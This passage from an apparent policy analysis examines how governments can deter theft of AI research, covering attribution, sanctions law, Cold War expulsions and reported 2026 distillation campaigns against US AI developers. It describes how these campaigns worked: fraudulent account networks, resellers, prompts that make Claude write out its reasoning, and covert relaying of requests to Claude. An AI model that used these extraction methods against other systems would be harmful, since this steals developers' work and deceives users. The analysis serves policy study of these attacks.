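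The inequality treats q as given, but in practice q depends on who else is stealing, as well as on whether a government can prove its case. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers facing one defender, who sees uncertain evidence of who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then run a smaller risk of punishment and attack more often.

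States have exploited the tendency to blame the obvious culprit. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a natural suspect at the time. A government that blamed China for every theft from an AI laboratory would make theft safer for other thieves, including companies in friendly countries.

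Baliga and colleagues show that pursuing too much certainty can weaken deterrence. For instance, a government that can sometimes obtain near-conclusive proof may stop acting on anything less. The defender does better to commit in advance to how it will respond to different kinds of evidence, which may mean responding less harshly when the evidence is especially ambiguous. It should also direct any extra severity at the attackers most likely to be deterred by it, who may not be the most aggressive ones. For AI theft, that might mean targeting a company that depends on foreign customers before an intelligence service that does not.

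### Something the sponsor would miss

S counts only the extra loss the theft causes the sponsor. Suppose a Chinese laboratory expects American chip controls to cost it $3,000 million whether or not it steals. If the United States threatens to respond to theft with restrictions worth $3,400 million, including those controls, stealing would add only $400 million to the laboratory's losses. That would not be enough to deter it even in the third row of the table, where S must exceed $500 million.

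The Soviet Union was in a similar position during the Cold War. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to it through a committee called CoCom, and the Soviet Union evaded the restrictions through smuggling, espionage and shipments via third countries. The restrictions responded to the military rivalry, so Soviet leaders had little reason to expect that giving up theft would end the restrictions. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) adds that even a short list of controls tends to grow, as the American list for China already has. A laboratory that expects tighter restrictions every year has less to lose by stealing.

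China has also reduced its own exposure. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) noted that Beijing has banned American models and restricted purchases of American chips, while still acquiring the technology by other means. But Lohn reported that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of AI chips despite restrictions on both sides. These companies evidently want hardware that their government would like them to do without, so a threat to the chip supply probably matters more to them than to Beijing.

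Losses from export controls can shrink over time as companies adapt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of civilian goods with military uses. They compared the restricted products with similar ones that narrowly escaped the rule. Affected Chinese companies imported far less of the restricted products, but raised their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patenting by 41.3 per cent. The companies still had to pay for that research, and advanced AI chips may be harder to replace than the products in the study. Even so, a threat to cut off supplies is most useful before a government carries it out, because companies that lose a supplier start looking for substitutes.

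Selling more to a rival can therefore make a later threat stronger. In January 2026 the US government stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of two powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to Chinese commercial buyers, and began considering each application separately. Just Security points out that this may give Chinese laboratories a legitimate source of American computing power. It also gives them something to lose, provided that Beijing lets them buy the chips. But the chips also help the laboratories catch up, which is a serious drawback of creating a threat this way.

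### Threats that a sponsor will believe

Libicki argues that a punishment must be painful enough to outweigh the gain from the offence but small enough that the other side believes it will happen. If the threat is very large, the other side may suspect that the punisher will back down for fear of retaliation. When security is weak and punishment is rare, as in the first row of the table, there may be no penalty that meets both conditions. Hardening makes it easier to find one.

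Libicki observes that leaders who expect a harsh response from the United States will lower that expectation each time it could have responded and did not. Adding a milder option can even do harm if the other side takes it as a sign that stronger measures are now unlikely. A government that always answered theft with criminal charges against people it could not arrest might give that impression. When the US government promised in spring 2026 to counter distillation, Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese AI laboratories.

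*Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* is more pessimistic and judges a threat to punish cyberespionage "probably not credible". The victim loses secrets but can still use its computers, the spying is hard to detect, the law of war rarely treats espionage as grounds for war, and every state spies. But the book assesses retaliation by cyberattack. It deliberately leaves out prosecution and diplomatic or economic measures, which it suggests may be wiser. Governments already prosecute spies and impose sanctions for many other reasons, so threats to use these measures are easier to believe. A government that spies is still open to the charge of hypocrisy, which it can answer only by punishing some kinds of spying and accepting others.

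### Sparing those who refrain

A threat also has to include a promise not to punish those who comply. Asia Society's *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that "One more step and I shoot" deters only with the implicit assurance "And if you stop, I won't". If someone expects to be shot either way, the threat gives them no reason to stop.

Suppose the government would impose the same penalty with probability r on a sponsor that had not stolen anything, through error or general hostility. Theft then pays if

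pB − C − (q − r)S > 0

In the last row of the table, an r of 0.1 raises the required penalty from about $167 million to $250 million. If the innocent are as likely to be punished as the guilty, no penalty is large enough to deter. *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* treats punishing the innocent as a worse mistake than letting the guilty escape, partly because it can turn a bystander into an enemy.

Iraq shows how a threat can fail without such a promise. After the 1991 Gulf War, it destroyed its programme to build weapons of mass destruction but never fully disclosed what it had done. During the 1990s its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions, and chose to defy the inspectors.

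*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less believable, so powerful states need a reputation for restraint. It supports this with a survey experiment in which Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China. That is indirect evidence about how Chinese leaders would judge a promise from Washington.

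Just Security says the aim should be to change what the laboratories do, and proposes lifting penalties in return for steps such as a verifiable commitment to stop distillation and dismantle the networks of fraudulent accounts. Compliance would be hard to verify because a laboratory could move the work to a contractor. A more basic problem is that the United States controls chip exports partly to preserve its lead in computing power, so a Chinese laboratory cannot end those controls by behaving honestly. An American government could still promise to keep the penalties for theft separate from the general controls and state what would end those penalties, but Chinese laboratories would have to believe that Congress and the next president would honour the promise.

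### What consequences cost the country that imposes them

Supporters of punishment can fairly say that hardening costs money and slows research every day, while a threat that works costs very little. But no threat will stop all espionage, so the government will have to punish thieves repeatedly. *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* contrasts this with ordinary policing, because foreign governments can retaliate against the state, while criminals seldom do.

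Just Security's proposed sanctions would burden cloud providers and users of Chinese AI, and China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. The United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths, metals that industry needs for products such as powerful magnets. Just Security recommends escalating in stages, tying each stage to documented conduct, and preparing for retaliation, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

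Criminal charges and public accusations cost little by comparison, but they also do less damage to a foreign sponsor. The claim that punishment costs less than near-perfect security is therefore convincing for the mildest measures but doubtful for those most likely to hurt the sponsor. The costs also fall on different companies. An AI developer pays for most of its own security, whereas manufacturers that depend on Chinese minerals could bear the cost of sanctions meant to protect it.

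Near-perfect security is the wrong comparison for most laboratories, since they can choose something less demanding. The hardening in the table still leaves the thief a one-in-ten chance of success, but it cuts the required penalty from $4.8 billion to $500 million. A government could probably impose a loss of that size on a single company without provoking a trade war.

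## Attribution: identifying the thief and proving it

A government can punish a theft only if it knows who was behind it. It has to identify the machines and accounts the thief used, the people who operated them, the organisation those people worked for, and whether a state ordered the theft. Each step is usually harder than the one before, and completing one does not settle the next. A network address in Shanghai may belong to a hijacked home router. An engineer who copies an American model may be doing it for an employer, a ministry or a private venture.

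*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015), the standard account of the subject, divides the work into levels. At the tactical level, investigators establish how an intrusion happened. At the operational level, they work out what the attackers were trying to do and what kind of group could have done it. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan argued that certainty comes in degrees and depends on how much time, skill and political will a government puts in, and that "attribution is what states make of it". Many people at the time instead thought of attribution as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve.

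### Tracing hackers since 2015

Governments have since become much better at tracing machines and naming the organisations behind them, partly because they share their findings. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) joined the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and foreign partners in attributing intrusions around the world to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, based on investigations in several countries. The FBI, the NSA and a US military cyber unit then published 36 pages on one group in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

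Investigators can sometimes trace an operation to a company. In 2024 American authorities took down Raptor Train, a network of more than 60,000 hijacked routers and other devices at its peak. Uren recounts that they linked the hackers who ran it to a Beijing cybersecurity firm, Integrity Technology Group.

Hackers have adapted, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre believes that most China-linked groups now work through networks of this kind. Several groups may use the same network, so finding the machines does not show which group was using them. Private firms seem to build many of these networks and could sell them to more than one customer.

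The market for hacking also makes state responsibility harder to establish. Leaked files from the Chinese contractor i-Soon showed it working with dozens of police and security bureaus across more than 30 provinces, and these bureaus often act semi-independently. A provincial bureau might commission a theft that nobody in Beijing ordered. Investigators who traced the theft to the contractor would still have to find out which bureau had paid, and then whether anyone more senior had approved it.

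### What each punishment requires

Even a government that is sure who stole the research may be unable to prove it. Its best evidence may come from an agent inside the foreign service, or from a communications channel that the service believes is secure. If the government publishes that evidence, it could lose the agent or the channel, along with everything it would have learned from them later.

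How much the government has to prove depends on what it wants to do.

| Consequence | What the US government has to establish | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | No legal test; agencies may state how confident they are | The agencies |
| Entity List | "Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party is acting against US national security or foreign policy | A committee of officials |
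| PAIPA sanctions | That a foreign person knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets that seriously threatens national security or economic stability | The president |
| Conviction for economic espionage | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant stole a trade secret, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government | A jury |

American intelligence agencies usually rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, and even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. The Entity List test, which IAPS sets out, requires facts that officials can point to, but they need not publish them. Just Security explains that listings and emergency sanctions rest on undisclosed records that often include classified intelligence. In a criminal trial, the defendant can challenge the evidence, so prosecutors may drop a charge to protect a source.

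The most damaging penalty therefore does not require the strictest proof. The government could cut a whole company off from American chips on evidence too weak to convict one of its engineers. Baliga and colleagues' warning against waiting for near-certainty seems to favour administrative measures over trials, at least against companies. But secret evidence may not persuade anyone else, and foreign governments that have not seen it have less reason to join in the punishment.

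### What the companies disclosed in February 2026

Distillation should be easier to trace than most thefts, because the copier sends every request to the developer's own servers. It therefore shows what a victim can prove under favourable conditions.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, according to *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*. OpenAI said the finding came from an internal review, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

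Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account. Of the more than 16 million exchanges it counted, over 13 million came from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot, and just over 150,000, or about 1 per cent, from DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic said it attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence", and its evidence addressed the first three of the four questions. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, which suggested that one operator controlled them. Request metadata, the technical details sent with each request, led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic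 to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms.

The metadata is probably the strongest of this evidence, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a senior employee's details to appear in a network of false accounts. A shared payment method is weaker evidence, since unrelated customers of one reseller might share one. The counts are harder to assess because one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, and Anthropic did not publish its method for separating them.

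Anthropic also did not publish any network addresses, account records or logs, though it said it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It had good reason to withhold this evidence, which would show copiers how they had been detected. But outsiders had to take its word on the central point, even though it competes with the companies it accused and used the same post to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

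### The White House memorandum and the September advisory

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agency heads a memorandum, NSTM-4 (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, "principally based in China", that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The memorandum named no company, according to Even Keel News (2026). The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. NSTM-4 gave the companies' accusations official backing but gave outsiders little new evidence.

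The NSA, the FBI and CISA went much further in a joint advisory on 8 September, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) and dating the campaigns back to at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had copied. They said Z.AI, for instance, had extracted billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus by mid-2026.

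The agencies also matched the copiers' methods to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and added several that it did not yet include, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Paganini (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* that their warning signs included accounts that run continuously and new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately. These signs help a developer spot copying but do not reveal which company is doing it.

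The published accounts differ on some details. Paganini reports that the agencies described Moonshot redirecting its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic had reported the same of MiniMax, and both companies may have done it. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies also listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had copied, an accusation Kratsios had made in June. Anthropic published new findings the same week, and the only attempt to copy Fable that it described was by Zhipu. The agencies may have had intelligence or records from other companies, but an outsider cannot tell which account is more complete.

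### Anthropic's second report and the problem of relayed traffic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, adding Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the original three. Alibaba's campaign was the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, over nine times the February total for the original three combined. Anthropic said that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and used the results to help train its Qwen models.

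Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic listed the web domains and a network address behind a chain of fake dating apps. It listed no comparable identifiers for distillation, though it described several of the copiers' techniques.

The report also shows that a request can mislead investigators about who is behind it. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and returned Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests this way, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic judged that one of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. The customer was using what appeared to be Kimi to analyse camera footage of a single person. An investigator who saw only that request might have concluded that the military was using Claude through false accounts, when the customer apparently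 did not know that Claude was involved.

Resellers make attribution even harder. Some accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries, so SenseTime had not made those requests itself. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, because banning them one at a time achieves little.

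OpenAI later made a narrower accusation. According to the American broadcaster VOA, OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. This link does not show that Moonshot told them to do it.

### How China answered

China's government has denied the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the White House claims "pure slander" in April. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman described American talk of distillation as a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that China's progress reflected its own scientific strength and urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", CNN reported. These replies did not address the evidence about particular accounts and employees.

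None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's claims either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Silence is weak evidence of guilt, since a company that expects sanctions has legal reasons to say nothing. Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not because of distillation. Even if the new architecture explains most of the improvement, Moonshot could still have copied Claude.

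### How much the copying helped

The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. That is a much stronger claim than saying that they copied. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified the day before NSTM-4 that public evidence did not show how much distillation had helped (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Toner thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese companies keep up. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but a company still needs chips, other data and skilled engineers.

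Anthropic reported that in its own research, distillation could bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected, but it published no figures. IAPS points out that a stronger model's answers do not always improve a weaker one, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The second doubt looks weaker for DeepSeek, which Anthropic found using Claude to grade answers for that kind of training. Kratsios accepted that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

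If Chinese releases slow down after American developers block the copying, it will be hard to tell whether the blocking or tighter chip controls caused the slowdown. The United States tightened those controls in November 2026, extending them to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was already late that month, and one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new controls could delay it into 2027.

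Because of this uncertainty, a government may overestimate the gain and impose sanctions that cost its own companies more than the theft did.

### Whether the state directed it

The agencies judged that Beijing probably knew of the copying. By CyberScoop's summary, they believe it tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. The Next Web remarked on how cautious the agencies were about the state's role, given how specific they were about technique.

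It is easy to believe that Beijing knew about the copying, at least in the later months. The State Department told Beijing in April what the United States was alleging, and most of the exchanges Anthropic counted took place after that. The Chinese government could have investigated, but there is no public sign that it did. This gives Washington a reasonable basis for accusing Beijing of tolerating the copying, but not of ordering it.

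Anthropic has accused states when it thought it had the evidence. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed a hacking operation on a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's two distillation reports name companies but do not claim that the government directed them. The most likely reason is that a developer sees the requests but not the instructions behind them. Finding those instructions would take a leak, a defector or an intelligence service.

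The Chinese state has used the results. CNAS notes that a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. But armies often buy commercial products whose development they did not direct.

Weak proof of a foreign government's role in a theft matters more for some consequences than for others. The Entity List test does not require state direction, so the US government can list a company for its own conduct. Prosecutors who charge economic espionage must prove a link to a foreign government, which caused difficulty in the case of the Google engineer Linwei Ding. Weak proof also reduces pressure on Beijing, because Chinese leaders can describe the copying as a dispute between companies.

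### Thefts that nobody notices

Distillation leaves the victim with millions of logged queries, but a thief who copies a model's weights may need to get in only once, and nothing goes missing. A company that sold a stolen model under its own name would risk detection, since the owner could compare the two models' answers. An intelligence service could avoid that risk by running the model on its own computers and never showing it to anyone. Even a suspicious resemblance would not prove that someone had stolen the weights, because distillation could also explain it.

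Victims do not always tell the public what they know, and a company may have commercial reasons to keep a theft quiet. Toner told the Senate that in 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took confidential information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024.

The earlier inequality shows how much this weakens a threat. Suppose a developer has a one-in-five chance of noticing that someone has stolen its weights, investigators then have an even chance of tracing the theft, and the government has an even chance of acting on what they find. The overall chance of punishment is one in twenty. In the earlier example of a $1,000 million model with weak security, the penalty needed to deter the theft doubles from $4,800 million to $9,600 million. If the developer were certain to notice, the penalty would fall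 to $1,920 million, even if the other two chances stayed the same.

Better monitoring inside laboratories would strengthen the threat of punishment even if it never stopped a theft. Without it, the government may have to rely on its own spies to identify the thief, perhaps an agent inside the organisation that received the stolen model weights. The government could not then name the thief in public without putting the agent at risk.

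## Expulsions and exposed spies: what states have paid for being caught

A government that cannot prove a theft in public can still expel the suspect if they are a diplomat. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 allows a state to declare any foreign diplomat *persona non grata*, or unwelcome, at any time and without giving a reason. *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), the International Court of Justice's judgment on Iran's seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, explains that states have this power because espionage by diplomats is hard to prove and hard to distinguish from their legitimate work of finding out about the host country. If abuses become serious, the host can close the mission or break off relations.

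Beyond diplomatic law, states have agreed very little about spying in peacetime. Terry (2020), in *The Riddle of the Sands*, finds no treaty or firm customary rule that explicitly covers it. Some lawyers consider it lawful, because states may do whatever they have not agreed to prohibit and nearly all of them spy. Others say it violates the target's sovereignty, as US Secretary of State Christian Herter told the Senate in 1960, and still others think international law neither allows nor forbids it. Terry would judge each operation separately and concludes that most, if not all, break existing rules. Lubin (2020), in *The Liberty to Spy*, argues that states have a liberty to spy but that nobody has a duty to tolerate it. That describes the custom fairly well, since governments spy on others and punish the foreign spies they catch.

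Punishment depends on domestic law, which can also have gaps. In 2020 the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, broke up a network of sources in the country's high-tech sector (AIVD, 2020). An officer of the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service, whose interests included artificial intelligence and semiconductors, had built the network from the embassy in The Hague. The Netherlands expelled the officer and a colleague. The AIVD confronted the sources and warned some of their employers, but working secretly for a foreign service was not in itself a crime under Dutch law at the time.

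In most countries, then, an officer with diplomatic cover goes home and the local agents face trial. An officer without immunity can also go to prison, but may be released early. Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who had targeted GE Aviation, was in custody from April 2018, when Belgium arrested him, and later received a 20-year sentence in the United States. President Biden cut the sentence short in November 2024, and the Department of Justice's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024) cites only the national interest. Radio Free Asia's *Beijing tests bilateral waters with US prisoner exchange* (2024) reported that Xu was among the Chinese nationals Washington exchanged for three Americans held in China. The Chinese government said the United States had held at least three of its citizens for "political purposes", according to Madhani and Lee (2024).

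Xu spent more than six years in custody, a much heavier penalty than expulsion. But a state that can recover its officers through prisoner swaps has less to fear from their arrest, and has a reason to keep foreign prisoners it can trade.

### Soviet officials expelled during the Cold War

At least 79 countries expelled more than 1,500 Soviet officials, most of them intelligence officers, between 1946 and 1991, according to Riehle's *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions* (2023). The true number is higher because governments kept some expulsions quiet. The United States expelled 94 Soviet officials between 1946 and 1983 and never announced 24 of those expulsions.

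Riehle, a former American counterintelligence analyst, found four reasons for these expulsions. Some followed a coup or political reversal that brought an anti-Soviet government to power, as in Ghana in 1966. At least 25 countries expelled officials for political interference, such as plotting coups or financing opposition groups. More than 200 expulsions came after defectors or agents inside the Soviet services identified intelligence officers. The most common reason was espionage, and those expulsions usually involved only one or two officers at a time.

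Expulsions after a coup are weak evidence about deterrence, because the new government would probably have wanted Soviet officials out whether or not they were spying. Expulsions for espionage are a better test, and the results are discouraging. The United States expelled at least one Soviet official in 36 of the 44 years from 1946 to 1989, and Moscow kept sending more. At least 17 officers reappeared in another country after being expelled, so for them expulsion amounted to a transfer. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico each expelled the same man, Dmitriy Dyakonov. The Soviet Union might still have spied more if nobody had expelled anyone, but we cannot tell from these figures.

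Expulsion also hurts the country that orders it, since Moscow usually expelled an equal number of that country's officials in return. The US State Department found in 1984 that the Soviet Union was less likely to retaliate when the evidence was strong and the case stayed out of the news. In 1986 the United States expelled 25 officers, Moscow expelled Americans in return, and Washington expelled 55 more. The State Department and the CIA reportedly worried that the United States might lose more than it gained, but President Reagan went ahead.

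Denmark, by contrast, let eleven KGB officers stay in Copenhagen in 1985, after Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had secretly worked for Britain, defected. The Danish security service had recommended expelling them, but the government judged it wiser to watch and obstruct officers it already knew than to start again with their replacements.

### Britain's expulsion of 105 officials in 1971

Soviet espionage in Britain grew during the 1960s, and Moscow refused to respond to British protests, according to *Giving the Russians a Bloody Nose* (2006). MI5, the domestic security service, feared that Russian intelligence officers would overwhelm its staff, and spent years urging governments to act. Aspects of History's *Espionage In The UK* describes officials' discussions before the decision to act. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, said the KGB gave high priority to scientific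 and technical secrets. The Cabinet Secretary asked whether Moscow would turn to *illegals*, officers who live abroad under false identities without diplomatic cover. The head of MI5 thought this would be difficult because illegals were much harder to run and could not recruit agents themselves.

On 24 September 1971, Britain expelled 90 Soviet officials and barred 15 others from returning in Operation Foot. A KGB officer, Oleg Lyalin, had defected three weeks earlier, but the CIA judged that the British had planned the expulsions months before. Under a strategy the Foreign Office called "the falling ceiling", Britain limited the number of Soviet officials in London and would lower the limit if it caught more of them spying. The strategy therefore penalized future spying as well as past spying.

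Moscow's retaliation was mild. It expelled four British embassy staff and barred ten former staff, according to the Military Intelligence Museum. The effect on Soviet spying was much greater. Andrew writes in *The later Cold War* that Operation Foot made Britain a hard target for the first time. For several years most Soviet agents in the country were inactive, and the KGB had to ask Cuban and allied Eastern European intelligence services to help fill the gap.

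The expulsions did not affect Geoffrey Prime, probably the KGB's most important British agent of the 1970s, who worked at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ until 1977. The KGB had recruited Prime in Berlin and ran him entirely from outside Britain. As Soviet intelligence partly recovered, it seems to have achieved most in scientific and technological espionage, though it had far less success in Britain than in the United States. The KGB asked its allies for help, which suggests it wanted British secrets as much as before but had lost most of the officers who could collect them.

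### The Farewell expulsions of 1983

The closest Cold War precedent for punishing the theft of AI research began in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a Soviet engineer who assessed stolen Western technology for the KGB, started passing its documents to French intelligence. The French code-named him Farewell. According to Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier*, the 4,000 documents showed that a KGB section called Line X had been collecting Western radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors on a huge scale, and had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of the requests it received. The documents also named more than 200 Line X officers and gave over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited.

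Line X had also exploited legitimate visits. About a third of the 100 members of one Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. According to defectors cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*, Line X officials boasted that what they collected was sometimes worth more than the KGB's annual budget. Even if they exaggerated, losing a few officers would not have persuaded a service that believed this to stop.

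The United States first responded by spoiling what Line X was stealing. In January 1982, Weiss, who worked on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed that American intelligence supply products the KGB was seeking, altered so that they would fail later. By Weiss's account, faulty chips went into Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss reasoned that if the KGB found out, it would distrust even the genuine material Line X collected. The operation therefore reduced the gain from theft rather than increasing the penalty. The damage is hard to verify, and Weiss had good reason to present his own idea as a success.

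France expelled 47 Soviet officials on 5 April 1983. It shared the names of other officers with its allies, and over the next several weeks nine more countries, including the United States, West Germany and Japan, expelled nearly 150. Riehle found no other case during the Cold War in which countries expelled Soviet officials together in this way.

The Christian Science Monitor's *French patience snapped by Soviet snooping on high-tech industries and military bases* reported that French counterespionage had known the extent of the spying, and the names of the diplomats involved, for at least three years. A former head of counterespionage had accused the Foreign Ministry of ignoring the spying. Early official statements implied that the names had come from another defector, Vladimir Kuzichkin, which drew attention away from Vetrov. By then the Soviet authorities had arrested Vetrov on unrelated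 charges, and they later executed him for espionage.

In 1991 two more KGB technology officers defected, one in Italy and one in Belgium, and revealed that the KGB had replaced the expelled officers and rebuilt the programme. This evidence, reported by Riehle, contradicts Weiss's claim that the heart of Soviet technology collection collapsed and "would not recover". The defection in Belgium led to further expulsions in 1992, including of officers who had handled an agent recruited as early as 1967. If the KGB kept that agent throughout, the agent continued spying after the largest coordinated expulsion of the Cold War.

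### Disruption and deterrence

An intelligence service is disrupted when it cannot carry on because its officers have gone or its agents have stopped working, and deterred when it could carry on but decides that the consequences would be too severe. Riehle describes the threat from a foreign service as the product of its intent, capability and opportunity. Expulsions temporarily reduced Soviet opportunity but barely changed intent or capability. The KGB posted some of its expelled officers to East Berlin, from where they could travel into West Germany.

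Disruption can still be valuable. In 2022 the head of MI6, Richard Moore, estimated that the expulsion of over 400 Russian officers had halved Russia's ability to spy in Europe. The setback to Line X came when the Soviet military needed designs for powerful computers. A delay might be even more valuable to an AI developer, whose lead may last only months. But expulsions remove people from embassies, and many of those who copy American models can do so from China.

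The closure of China's Houston consulate in July 2020 shows that a severe diplomatic penalty may do little if it misses the people responsible. The State Department said it acted to protect American intellectual property and private information, according to Axios' *U.S. orders China's Houston consulate to close* (2020). BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported that officials wanted to signal less patience with economic espionage. But The Intercept (2020) reported that the claim that Houston was the centre of the theft baffled many people in the city, including some with direct knowledge of past investigations. China responded by closing the American consulate in Chengdu (Benarrous, Handley and Ramirez, 2020).

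Washington's explanation also weakened the signal. The Deputy Secretary of State told the Senate that the closure was a response to a series of abuses, including unequal treatment of American diplomats, companies and journalists. Beijing could not tell whether stealing less technology would have kept the consulate open.

### What 174 exposed operations did to relations between states

Mass expulsions are unusual, so they are a poor guide to the consequences a state normally faces when one of its operations is exposed. *Bilateral Consequences of Compromised Intelligence Operations, 1985-2020*, Chris Taylor's study for Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 174 exposed operations by 28 countries and rates the damage to relations between the spying state and its target.

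| Damage to relations | What it typically involved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A lasting change, such as a broken alliance or war | 0 |
| Critical | Expulsions by the score, or closed missions; recovery took years | 10 |
| Significant | Expulsions beyond the people directly involved; recovery took months | 16 |
| Minor or negligible | At most a few expulsions and a routine protest; recovery took days or weeks | 148 |

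The type of operation best predicted serious damage. Of the 26 cases that caused critical or significant damage, 17 involved violence, destruction or spying on the personal communications of foreign leaders. Russia's interference in the 2016 US election also caused critical damage. Over 98 per cent of cases of ordinary spying by human agents caused minor or negligible damage.

The target's history mattered too. Germany reacted strongly to American surveillance of Chancellor Angela Merkel, who had grown up under the East German secret police, while Mexico's response to the alleged surveillance of its president was muted. Accused states that denied everything fared worse than those that were openly unrepentant. Denial may not have caused the extra damage, since states may be more likely to deny their worst operations.

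Relative power explained little. Publicity was associated with serious damage, but Taylor concluded that it usually resulted from the dispute and seldom caused it. The study's summary says that spying on adversaries did less harm than spying on neutral countries, but its figures suggest the opposite. Serious damage followed in 12.5 per cent of cases involving adversaries and 6.4 per cent of those involving neutrals. Spying on allies led to serious damage most often, in 21.4 per cent of cases.

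The sample contains only operations that became public, while many governments settle such matters privately or deliberately ignore them. It leaves out Cold War cases between the United States and the Soviet Union, and includes economic espionage only where relations between states were an important part of the case. Taylor judged in hindsight how offensive each operation was, and acknowledged that a severe reaction can make an operation look worse. In The Strategist's *Not so risky after all* (2025), Taylor adds that the study does not count other consequences for the spying state, such as lost intelligence capabilities and danger to the people involved. For an intelligence service, these may be the main consequences of getting caught.

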